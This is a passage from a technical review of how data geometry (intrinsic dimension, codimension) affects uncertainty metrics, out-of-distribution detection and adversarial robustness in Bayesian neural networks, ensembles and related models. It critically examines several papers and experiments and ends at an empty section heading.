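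The likelihoods were higher for in-distribution data than for out-of-distribution data across ten pairs of datasets. But a version that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, worked about as well. So the information about how familiar an image was must have come from the pretrained network's similarity score, which set the amount of noise, and not from the flow's density for the image.

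Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give an image a high density and still never generate it. The probability of generating something in a region is roughly the density times the volume, so a very thin region can have a high density and almost no probability. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99.9% of its probability on a flat sheet and 0.1% on a distant thread. Both are 0.0001 thick, in units where their other dimensions have size 1. The sheet is thin in one direction and the thread in two, so the density is about ten times higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. Images of house numbers correspond to the thread and CIFAR-10 photographs to the sheet, because house numbers vary in fewer ways.

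This suggests also testing an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the image can change while staying where the model's density is high. One can estimate it from the trained model. Kamkari and colleagues flag an image if either its likelihood or its local intrinsic dimension is low. The table gives the AUROC for the likelihood alone and for both tests together.

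| Training images | OOD images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
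| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |

The large improvement on the upside-down cases is good evidence for the geometric explanation. The figures for the combined test are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best possible pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, which an engineer could not identify without examples of the OOD images. Even so, both models separated faces from CIFAR-10 photographs poorly.

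## Theory: what changes when the data have few dimensions

The number of dimensions that images occupy affects classifiers as well as density models, because a classifier learns only from the directions in which its training data vary. For example, if every training point lies on the line x₂ = 0, two models can agree everywhere on the line and disagree a short distance from it.

### Two models and a line

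Suppose a point's true class is A if x₁ is positive and B if x₁ is negative, whatever the value of x₂. Two models compute the raw scores, or logits, 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂, and each model's probability of A is the sigmoid of its score. On the line, x₂ = 0 and both scores equal 2x₁, so no amount of training data from the line can distinguish the models. The table also includes pairs of models with the same slope on x₂.

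| Slopes on x₂ | Input | Probability of A in each model | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | (1, 0) | 0.881, 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0 |
| 3 and −3 | (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 3 and −3 | (1, 1) | 0.993, 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.658 | 0.347 |
| −3 and −3 | (1, 1) | 0.269, 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.582 | 0 |
| −3 and −3 | (1, 2) | 0.018, 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0 |
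| 0 and 0 | (1, 1) | 0.881, 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0 |

The point (0, 0) is ambiguous but lies on the line, so predictive entropy is at its maximum and mutual information is zero. At (1, 1), which is off the line, the model with slope −3 switches to class B. The average prediction still favours A, and mutual information rises to about 0.35. Only mutual information is higher at the off-manifold point than at the ambiguous one.

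If both models have slope −3, they switch to B together and mutual information stays at zero. At (1, 2) both are confidently wrong, and predictive entropy is only 0.090, well below its value at the ordinary point (1, 0). Yet this pair makes exactly the same predictions on the line as the pair with opposite slopes. Mutual information is therefore a good proxy only if the models differ off the manifold, and tests on ordinary data cannot show whether they do.

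### Gradients that cancel on average

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Against a BNN, an attacker averages this gradient over the sampled networks. In the example, the gradients along x₂ at (1, 0) are equal and opposite for slopes 3 and −3, so they average to zero and give the attacker no information about which way to leave the line.

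Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this cancellation is general. They start with a network that has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss stays at zero along the manifold, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. If the manifold has as many dimensions as the input space, no perpendicular direction exists and the gradient is zero. Otherwise, a flexible enough network can have any slope in the perpendicular directions without changing its predictions on the manifold, so every network has a counterpart with the same predictions there and the opposite gradient. Since both fit the data equally well, a prior that favours neither gives them the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel.

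The last step has a gap. Every network has a mirror image, but the posterior may not give both sides equal probability. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same six researchers later called this step a conjecture and proved a more specific version of it. Their proof uses the fact that a BNN with independent Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become infinitely wide.

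The average score of such a process at an input x is a weighted sum of terms K(x, x′), one for each training point x′. For a fully connected network, K depends only on the dot products x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′. Suppose the data lie in a linear subspace, and v is a direction perpendicular to it. By the chain rule, the derivative of each term along v is a combination of v·x and v·x′. Both are zero when x is in the subspace, so the derivative of the sum is zero there. For instance, if the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, then x·x′ does not depend on x₂, and the derivative of x·x = x₁² + x₂² with respect to x₂ is 2x₂, which is zero on the line.

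The theorem therefore assumes infinite width, the exact posterior, and a flat manifold that passes through the origin. Zero loss is needed only to remove the gradient along the manifold. In directions off the manifold, the gradient cancels for any amount of data. The manifolds of real images are curved. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation there, because under many kernels only nearby training points have much influence, but they do not prove it.

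They also measured the gradients of finite networks on data along the line x₁ = x₂. For BNNs sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the average gradient off the line was 0.056 with 16 hidden units and 0.013 with 512. For networks with ordinary training, it was 0.434 and 0.123. Even a tiny gradient can be useful to an attacker, though, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's sign and changes every pixel by the same fixed amount.

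The cancellation can also fail when the average is over a small sample of models. With three models whose slopes are 3, −3 and −3, the average probability of A at (1, 1.5) is 0.383, so the attack succeeds. Mutual information there is 0.48, so a detector could still detect the attack.

A zero gradient also does not imply that a prediction is stable. For example, a score of 1 − x₂² has zero gradient at x₂ = 0 but changes sign just beyond x₂ = 1. An attacker who starts from a random nearby point, or who tries changes without computing gradients, could find this sign change. The theorem gives no guarantee against gradient-free attacks, and researchers dispute how robust BNNs are in practice.

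The theorem also covers only the average gradient. The gradient generally varies across sampled networks, so each network may remain easy to attack. This variance is useful for the uncertainty metrics because networks with opposite slopes disagree off the manifold. Carbone and colleagues point out that some ensembles lack this variety. In bootstrapping, for example, each model trains on a different random resample of the data, which makes the models vary along the manifold but not off it.

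### The cost of unconstrained weights

The same random slopes can make a BNN less accurate. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied BNNs under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not.

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black (zero), so the weights on them have no effect during training. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random weights there. If noise brightens the corners at test time, those random weights pass it on to the rest of the network. Ordinary training instead seeks the most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The usual prior penalises large weights, so these weights are zero in the MAP solution and noise in the corners does not affect the network's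 output.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that this happens in any direction along which the training data do not vary. For convolutional networks, the result applies to the small patches that the first layer processes. To test the result, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The MAP network was very robust to this noise and the BNN was not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust, as the theory predicts.

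The loss of accuracy can be large. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a BNN sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the MAP network, even though the BNN was more than five percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. On foggy or brightened MNIST images, a BNN with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) describes the same weakness and proposes a correction, ShiftMatch, based on statistics of the training images.

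These results are compatible with the cancellation theorem, which concerns very small steps. Suppose the score for A is 2·max(0, x₁ + wx₂) − 1, with w = 3 in one model and w = −3 in the other. At (0.25, 0) both scores are −0.5, so both models predict B, and their gradients along x₂ cancel. At (0.25, 1) the scores are 5.5 and −1, because the ReLU keeps the second score from falling below −1. The average probability of A is now 0.632, so the averaged prediction changes from B to A. A MAP model with w = 0 has a score of −0.5 at both points, so it predicts B at both.

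Mutual information at (0.25, 1) is 0.35 for the two disagreeing models. An ensemble whose members all have w = 0 would have zero mutual information there, so it would answer correctly but without any sign that the input was unfamiliar. Disagreement between members makes a shift detectable, but it also makes the prediction worse.

Deep ensembles average several MAP solutions, which explains why they perform well under covariate shift. This also suggests that how much their members disagree off the manifold depends on whether training explicitly penalizes large weights. Without a penalty, the weights on constant inputs stay at their random initial values, which differ between members, whereas a penalty shrinks them towards zero in every member.

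As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that allows little variation in directions where the data barely vary. This prior made BNNs competitive with deep ensembles, especially on images from related datasets, though they remained worse than MAP on images with altered contrast. The experiments measured accuracy, not OOD detection. Since the prior works by removing disagreement off the manifold, it could make mutual information less useful there.

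### Estimating the number of dimensions

The number of directions that the training data leave unconstrained depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which researchers have to estimate from samples. Local principal component analysis (PCA) estimates it by counting the directions in which a point and its neighbours vary substantially.

Other estimators use only distances. In m dimensions, the volume within a radius r grows as r^m, so the number of neighbours should grow at the same rate. For example, if doubling the radius gives 32 (2^5) times as many neighbours, m is 5.

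The maximum likelihood estimator applies this idea to the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

m ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) ].

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimension of 1.7, while 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5. Similar distances indicate many dimensions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface.

The two-nearest-neighbour method, TwoNN, estimates the intrinsic dimension m of the data using only the ratio μ, the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) gives the density of μ as mμ^(−(m+1)), which implies a median of 2^(1/m). The second neighbour is therefore typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only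 3.5% farther in twenty.

The following estimates come from *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024).

| Images | Input dimensions | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
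| The same photographs, 320 × 320 pixels | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

Whether digits or CIFAR-10 photographs have more dimensions depends on the estimator, and so does any claim that a metric works better at a higher intrinsic dimension. TwoNN also underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, a problem that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) discuss in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The codimension, which is the number of input dimensions left over, is much less sensitive to these errors. It is at least 95% of the input dimensions by every estimate in the table.

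### Codimension and vulnerability

Haldar and colleagues proved that a larger codimension can make a network easier to attack. They studied a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on several clusters of points. Each cluster lies close to a d-dimensional sheet in a D-dimensional space, and the sheets have small random offsets from one another in the remaining D − d dimensions. An offset helps identify the cluster, so the trained network gives it some weight. During training the offset acts like a constant added to each cluster, but an attacker can change it.

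New points from the same clusters are classified correctly with high probability, yet a change off the sheets can also fool the network with high probability. Let g = D − d be the codimension and τ the typical size of an offset in each coordinate. Apart from constants that depend on the clusters, the largest change this attack makes to any coordinate is at most of order

d √(log g) / (gτ),

which goes to zero as g grows. The total length of the change falls at first and then levels off.

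The result for single coordinates is partly arithmetic. A change of total length 3, spread evenly, alters each of 100 coordinates by 0.3 but each of 10,000 coordinates by only 0.03. The fall in total length is therefore better evidence that the extra dimensions themselves reduce robustness.

An experiment with padded MNIST images supports it. The researchers put a border of grey pixels around each digit, which enlarged the image from 28 × 28 pixels to sizes such as 34 × 34. The border adds no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged. As it got wider, the total length an attack needed to succeed fell and then levelled off.

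The effect of intrinsic dimension is less clear. In simulations with 2,000 input dimensions, Haldar and colleagues found that networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension d increased. But their theory assumes that the cluster centres lie √d from the origin, and the simulated centres also moved outwards as d grew, so increasing d also strengthened the signal. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) cites an opposite result for nearest neighbours, that smaller changes are enough to reorder a point's neighbours when the local dimension is high.

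Vulnerability also rose with image resolution in a much larger experiment. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three sets of images at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Some networks had adversarial training, meaning that they also trained on attacked images. One of these was a ResNet-50 that classified vegetable seeds. The mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 0.000242 at the lowest resolution to 0.0000432 at the highest, so the typical change per pixel fell from 1.6% to 0.7% of the full range.

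Several older theorems imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, but they assume that each class is spread widely through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting a box around each class. For the seed images, the box's average width per dimension (a geometric mean, with pixel values between 0 and 1) was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. The classes occupy so little of the space that one of the best-known theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative. The researchers do not determine whether the growing vulnerability comes from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

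The relation between codimension and attacks also appears inside networks. Altinisik and colleagues measured the ratio of each layer's intrinsic dimension to its total number of dimensions. Where this ratio was low, adversarial examples tended to lie farther from the main directions of the data. The ratio was lowest in the early layers of image classifiers and text-generating language models, but in the later layers of BERT and RoBERTa, which encode text for tasks such as classification.

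### Local intrinsic dimensionality as a detector

If attacks push inputs off the data manifold, the dimension of an input's surroundings might reveal an attack directly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) built a detector on this idea in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the dimension estimated from the distances between an input and its neighbours. An adversarial example should have neighbours from more than one part of the data manifold, and together these span more dimensions than the neighbours of an ordinary image.

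At each layer of the network, the detector estimates LID from an input's nearest neighbours among about 100 ordinary images. A logistic regression trained on ordinary, noisy and attacked images combines the estimates. The researchers compared this detector with one that used the variation in predictions over 50 passes with dropout. The table gives the AUROC for three of their five attacks.

| Dataset | Attack | Dropout uncertainty | LID |
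|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One gradient step | 0.324 | 0.969 |
| MNIST | Fixed number of gradient steps | 0.255 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | Optimisation of the smallest change | 0.713 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | One gradient step | 0.705 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed number of gradient steps | 0.973 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimisation of the smallest change | 0.914 | 0.989 |

The dropout score of 0.973 is misleading. When Ma and colleagues trained the dropout detector on the one-step attack and tested it on the attack with a fixed number of steps, its AUROC was 0.027. The two values add up to 1, as they would if the detectors ranked the images by the same number in opposite orders. The fixed-step attack continues well past the decision boundary, and its images have less dropout uncertainty than ordinary ones. A detector trained on that attack can learn to flag low uncertainty, but an engineer who assumed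 that attacks raise uncertainty would miss nearly all of the attack's images. The LID detector scored 0.916 on the same transfer test.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack designed to lower LID while changing the predicted class, but it failed on at least 95.7% of images on every dataset. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains why this was weak evidence of robustness. The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, so any failure meant that the search had got stuck, not that no adversarial example existed. LID is hard to optimise with gradients because it depends on which points are the nearest neighbours. But an attacker doesn't need to optimise it, because adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong class fooled the detector even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

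Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, likewise found that detection depended on the confidence of the adversarial examples. LID was also ineffective against examples made with a different network and then transferred. A plausible reason for the failure at high confidence is that the attack moves an image's features so deep into the wrong class that all its neighbours come from that class, which would make its surroundings look ordinary again.

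Later work measures dimension in other spaces. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), which studies attacks on language models, reports that LID computed word by word did not separate adversarial prompts from harmless ones. A version computed for whole prompts did, averaging 19.5 on adversarial prompts and 3.5 on harmless ones. *GradID* (2025) measures the dimension of the gradients with respect to the network's weights, and predicts that it will be lower for adversarial inputs than for natural ones. Whether an attack should raise or lower the dimension therefore depends on the space in which it is measured.

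### The images a network is confident about

Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimensions of the set of images that a network classifies confidently, rather than those of its data. They defined the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all possible images for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough.

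They use TwoNN and the participation ratio. The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. For each class of CIFAR-10 photographs, the participation ratio is about 10, and TwoNN gives 20 to 24. For the perceptual manifolds of a standard network with no robustness to attack, the participation ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

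A network with such a large perceptual manifold is confident about a vast range of meaningless images. With ten classes, if the highest probability is above 0.9, predictive entropy is below 0.545, out of a maximum of 2.303. Most of the samples look like noise to a person, but they would count as fairly certain predictions under a threshold on that network's entropy.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, greater robustness was associated with fewer dimensions. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250 and TwoNN estimates of about 150, still far above the values for natural images. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples began to resemble horses, dogs and deer.

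The researchers suggest a geometric cause. A perceptual manifold with more dimensions fills more of the image space, so any image is closer to it. In their simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. In the real networks, random noise also had to be changed less to reach the perceptual manifolds with more dimensions.

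Strictly speaking, though, these numbers measure how widely the samples spread, not the dimension of the perceptual manifold. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, every sufficiently similar image does too. The manifold therefore extends in all 3,072 directions for both robust and standard networks. The spread of the samples depends on how the researchers collected them. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to random noise, the samples remain close to random noise, which varies about equally in every direction. So the sampling method itself produces some of the correlation with robustness.

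The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for some networks than for others. On CIFAR-10 test images, the robust networks typically assigned the correct class a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often assigned it 95% or more. For a robust network, the perceptual manifold therefore consists of images that it classifies more confidently than most real photographs.

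## Experiments that vary the geometry of the data

In theory, models can disagree most in directions along which the training data do not vary, so metrics based on disagreement should work better on data with many such directions. Penrod and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same six kinds of model on three datasets with different geometry. They concluded that geometry helps determine which models and metrics work well. Their conclusion fits the theory, but the datasets differ in so many other ways that the results are only weak evidence for it.

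### Six models and three datasets

The three datasets are the half moons, the clusters along a line, and MNIST. Penrod and colleagues count the half moons' crescents as full-dimensional. For the first two datasets, which lie in the plane, they placed clusters of OOD points by hand at several distant positions. For MNIST, they used the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs.

Four of the models make several predictions for each input: a BNN, a deep ensemble (20 networks on the line data and 30 on MNIST), MC dropout (100 passes on MNIST) and SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian). SWAG keeps training a network at a constant learning rate, fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights the network passes through, and samples networks from that distribution.

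The other two are distance-aware models, which need only one network. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class in the network's feature space and measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the centre of the assigned class. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch distances and ends in an approximate Gaussian process whose variance grows away from the training data. Ten random draws of the raw scores from this last layer replace an ensemble.

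The researchers computed expected entropy, predictive entropy and pairwise KL for every model except DUQ, which has no set of predictions to compare. For DUQ they used the distance and the entropy of its single prediction.

Their attack assumes that the attacker can query a model but cannot see its weights. They first trained a proxy, an ordinary network that imitates the target model's predictions ŷ. They then searched for a change δ that raises the proxy's loss L by repeating the step

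δ ← P(δ + α∇L(f(x + δ), ŷ)),

where f is the proxy, α is the step size, and P shortens δ whenever its length exceeds a limit ε. Finally, they gave the changed input to the target model. The attack succeeds to the extent that the target's decision boundaries lie where the proxy's do.

On the line data, they replaced this attack with random shifts. They moved each point either along the line or at right angles to it, by a normally distributed amount with mean ε or −ε and standard deviation 0.5.

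### Results

The table gives accuracy on attacked inputs. The last column is the average length of the change to an MNIST image.

| Model | Half moons, target | MNIST, target | MNIST, proxy | Length of change, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 39.9% | 90.2% | 5.9% | 2.70 |
| MC dropout | 36.9% | 90.4% | 6.8% | 3.30 |
| SNGP | 36.2% | 85.5% | 3.5% | 4.18 |
| DUQ | 30.6% | 43.5% | 2.2% | 8.74 |
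| Deep ensemble | 39.6% | 85.9% | 3.5% | 10.92 |
| SWAG | 39.6% | 37.8% | 8.5% | 12.41 |

On half moons, the attack reduced every model's accuracy to below chance (50%), with little difference between models. They differed much more in OOD detection, where only DUQ and SNGP did well. The other four models' uncertainty also rose outside the data, but their sampled networks had similar, simple decision boundaries. These networks could therefore all make the same confident prediction for an OOD cluster far from those boundaries, which is consistent with the results on convergence far from the data.

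The pattern reversed on MNIST. All six models were more uncertain about clothing than about digits, but their accuracy under attack ranged from 38% to 90%.

Penrod and colleagues used the line data to explain the reversal. The members of the deep ensemble separated the clusters with boundaries at many angles, because the data did not fix the angle. Their predictions therefore disagreed almost everywhere off the line, which made the ensemble's uncertainty high there. SWAG, the BNN and MC dropout showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. A shift off the line could move a point across one member's boundary while the other members still classified it correctly, so the ensemble was more robust to such shifts than DUQ, which has a single boundary. Shifts along the line hurt all six models about equally, which is unsurprising, since they move points towards clusters of the other class.

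DUQ's uncertainty also rose off the line, but ordinary training alone would not guarantee this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DUQ, considers a label that does not depend on the input x₂. A classifier can ignore x₂ and would then fail to flag x₂ = 1,000 as unusual. Forcing the network to respond to x₂ makes such values detectable but can make accurate classification harder.

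### Which metric for which task

In maps of the plane, expected entropy was highest where the classes overlap, and pairwise KL was highest away from the data. Predictive entropy was high in both regions. Penrod and colleagues used these maps to derive recommendations for models that make several predictions, but the paper's analysis and conclusion differ on one recommendation.

| Data | Inputs to detect | Metric in the analysis | Metric in the conclusion |
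|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the input space | Attacked | Expected entropy | Expected entropy |
| Fill the input space | OOD | Pairwise KL | Pairwise KL |
| Near a low-dimensional manifold | Attacked | Pairwise KL or predictive entropy | Pairwise KL |
| Near a low-dimensional manifold | OOD | Pairwise KL or predictive entropy | Expected entropy |

The analysis assumes that OOD inputs usually lie off a low-dimensional manifold, in regions where models disagree. But the conclusion treats OOD images as on-manifold, which favours expected entropy. A picture of a shoe may lie on some manifold of natural images, but it does not lie on the manifold of handwritten digits, the only images these networks were trained on. The analysis therefore fits the paper's own explanation better than the conclusion does.

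Neither version is based on measured detection rates. The researchers present the OOD results as plots, without an AUROC for each metric. Schweighofer and colleagues computed AUROCs for detecting attacked images, and epistemic uncertainty metrics did worse than total and aleatoric ones. That contradicts the advice to use pairwise KL for attacked images.

### Problems with the robustness figures

The researchers tuned each attack to fool the proxies to a similar degree, which on MNIST required changes of very different lengths. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 2.70 spread evenly over the 784 pixels alters each by 0.10, and one of length 12.41 alters each by 0.44. On that scale, blanking out a typical digit is a change of length about 9. The attacks on the deep ensemble and SWAG may therefore have made some digits unrecognisable, and a wrong answer on an unrecognisable digit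 is not evidence that a model is fragile.

Longer changes are generally harder to withstand, so one model is clearly more robust than another only if it was more accurate under a longer change. Only three of the fifteen pairs meet this condition: MC dropout narrowly beats the BNN, and the deep ensemble beats both SNGP and DUQ. SWAG had the lowest accuracy but also faced the longest changes, so its last place may be an artefact of the tuning.

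Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the attack's success rate at 90% and comparing the smallest input change that achieved it. On one of their three datasets, which model was most robust depended on image resolution. It was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and a CLIP-based classifier with JPEG-compressed inputs at 400. A ranking of models at one input size may therefore not hold at another.

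The use of proxies to craft the attacks also makes the results harder to interpret, because a target's high score could mean either that it was robust or that the proxy was a poor copy of it. On half moons, the proxies' accuracy on attacked points was 30–40%, about the same as the targets', so nearly everything that fooled a proxy fooled its target. On MNIST, the proxies scored below 9% and the targets up to 90%. Two boundaries that both separate the crescents can't differ much in a plane, but two networks that agree on digits can differ in hundreds of other directions. An attack using the target's own gradients could have distinguished these explanations. The BNN's 90% also doesn't test the theorem that a BNN's gradients cancel, because the attacker never used those gradients.

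The half-moons experiment used a limit ε of 0.6 for all six models. In the usual version of the dataset, each crescent is half of a circle of radius 1, and its tip is 0.5 away from the other crescent. A change of 0.6 can therefore move a point from one class onto the other, so even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy.

The random shifts on the line data are weaker than an attack. Suppose moving a point up by 2 flips its prediction, but moving it down by 2 does not. Random shifts would flip the prediction about half the time, while an attacker would always move the point up.

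### Whether dimension is the cause

Half moons and MNIST differ in more than dimension. Half moons has two classes and MNIST has ten, and Penrod and colleagues used small fully connected networks for the first and convolutional networks for the second. The BNNs also differed. They sampled the one for the line data with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the settings they list for MNIST describe gradient training with a penalty on the KL divergence, which is how people fit variational BNNs.

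The experiments also used only one OOD set per dataset, and Fashion-MNIST is an easy one. Hein and colleagues separated the same two datasets well with a single network trained on digits, so the result doesn't show that disagreement between models off the manifold caused the greater uncertainty on clothing. Distant clusters in a plane and pictures of clothing also differ in how hard they are to detect, and no common scale exists for comparing them.

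Training may also matter. The ensemble members for the line data trained for 500 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001. Those for MNIST trained for 5 passes at 0.00001, so they may have kept more of their random starting weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows how strongly the amount of training can affect disagreement. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on an artificial problem whose true mutual information is always 0.368 nats. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

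The two plane datasets are closer to a fair comparison, since both have two inputs and were tested with mostly the same networks. But the dimension of half moons is open to dispute. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) lists it as one-dimensional, because without noise each crescent is a curve and a single angle gives the position of a point on it. Noise thickens the curves into bands, so whether the dataset counts as two-dimensional depends on how much noise the experimenter adds and how thick a band has to be to qualify.

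The gap between the classes is another possible cause. Take two round clusters of radius 0.5 centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0). They vary equally in both directions, so their codimension is zero. A straight boundary through the origin still separates them if it tilts up to 84° from the vertical. If the clusters shrink onto the horizontal axis, the codimension becomes one, but the limit rises only to 90°. The boundaries in an ensemble could therefore vary in tilt almost as much in either case. The interlocking crescents leave much less room for variation, because no straight line separates them. The difference that Penrod and colleagues attribute to dimension could therefore come from how closely the classes fit together. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) likewise connects vulnerability to how well the classes separate along the manifold.

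On the line data, the results for SWAG, the BNN and MC dropout also varied greatly with the random seed. Two MC dropout models that differed only in their seed had different boundaries and uncertainty maps. The researchers attribute this to the many boundaries that fit the clusters equally well. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that any ranking of these three models on the line data needs to be averaged over many seeds.

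### Later and better-controlled experiments

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to both vary intrinsic dimension or codimension while holding the rest fixed and measure predictive entropy, mutual information or variance in classifiers. Several studies do one or the other.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) reports the best-controlled of these experiments. The data were two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane, one for each class, with 1,000 training points on each. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then added input dimensions in which every point has the value zero, which changes the codimension but not the points, the gap between the circles or the density of the data. Averaged over 20 retrainings, the networks' robustness fell steadily as the codimension grew.

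A nearest-neighbour classifier resisted the same adversarial examples almost perfectly, so the errors were avoidable with this data. The attacks also changed the inputs in the directions the manifold hypothesis predicts. For a one-step attack, 88% of the changes were within 10° of a direction perpendicular to the circles in codimension 1, and 93% were in codimension 500. This is good evidence that codimension affects robustness, and unlike the comparison between half moons and MNIST, it has no obvious alternative explanation in the data. But nobody recorded whether the networks' uncertainty rose on these adversarial examples.

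*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) describes a simulation in which OOD detection got worse as the input dimension rose from 100 to 1,000, with the distance between ordinary and OOD data held fixed. The number of nonzero entries in each class's mean also rose, which spread the signal over more inputs, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of codimension. It did not compare disagreement among several models either.

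Salvatore and colleagues varied the networks but not the data. On ImageNet, as on CIFAR-10, the more robust networks were confident about sets of images that spread over fewer dimensions. This correlation across trained networks doesn't show what would happen if the training data had fewer dimensions.

A formula by Young comes closest to linking codimension and disagreement, although only for linear regression. Suppose there are more input dimensions than training points, and each member of an ensemble starts from random weights with standard deviation α. Gradient descent changes the weights only within the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. The members end up agreeing there and keep their random starting weights everywhere else. The variance of their predictions at an input x is

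α² ‖x_off‖²,

where x_off is the part of x outside the span.

The formula implies that the effect of codimension depends on how far inputs move. With α = 0.1, an input that moves off the span by a total length of 2 has a variance of 0.04 whether there are 40 unused dimensions or 400. If it moves by 0.5 in every unused dimension, the variance is 0.1 with 40 of them and 1.0 with 400. Testing with an attack that has a limit on total length and testing with noise of a fixed size per pixel could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether codimension improves detection.

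Young tested the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, 60 input dimensions and 20 training points. The formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9% as α varied over a factor of about 300. Young kept the dimensions fixed, so the predicted effect of codimension remains untested. According to the formula, how much the models disagree depends on α, a training setting that need not reflect how much the data leave unknown.

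### An experiment that would separate the causes

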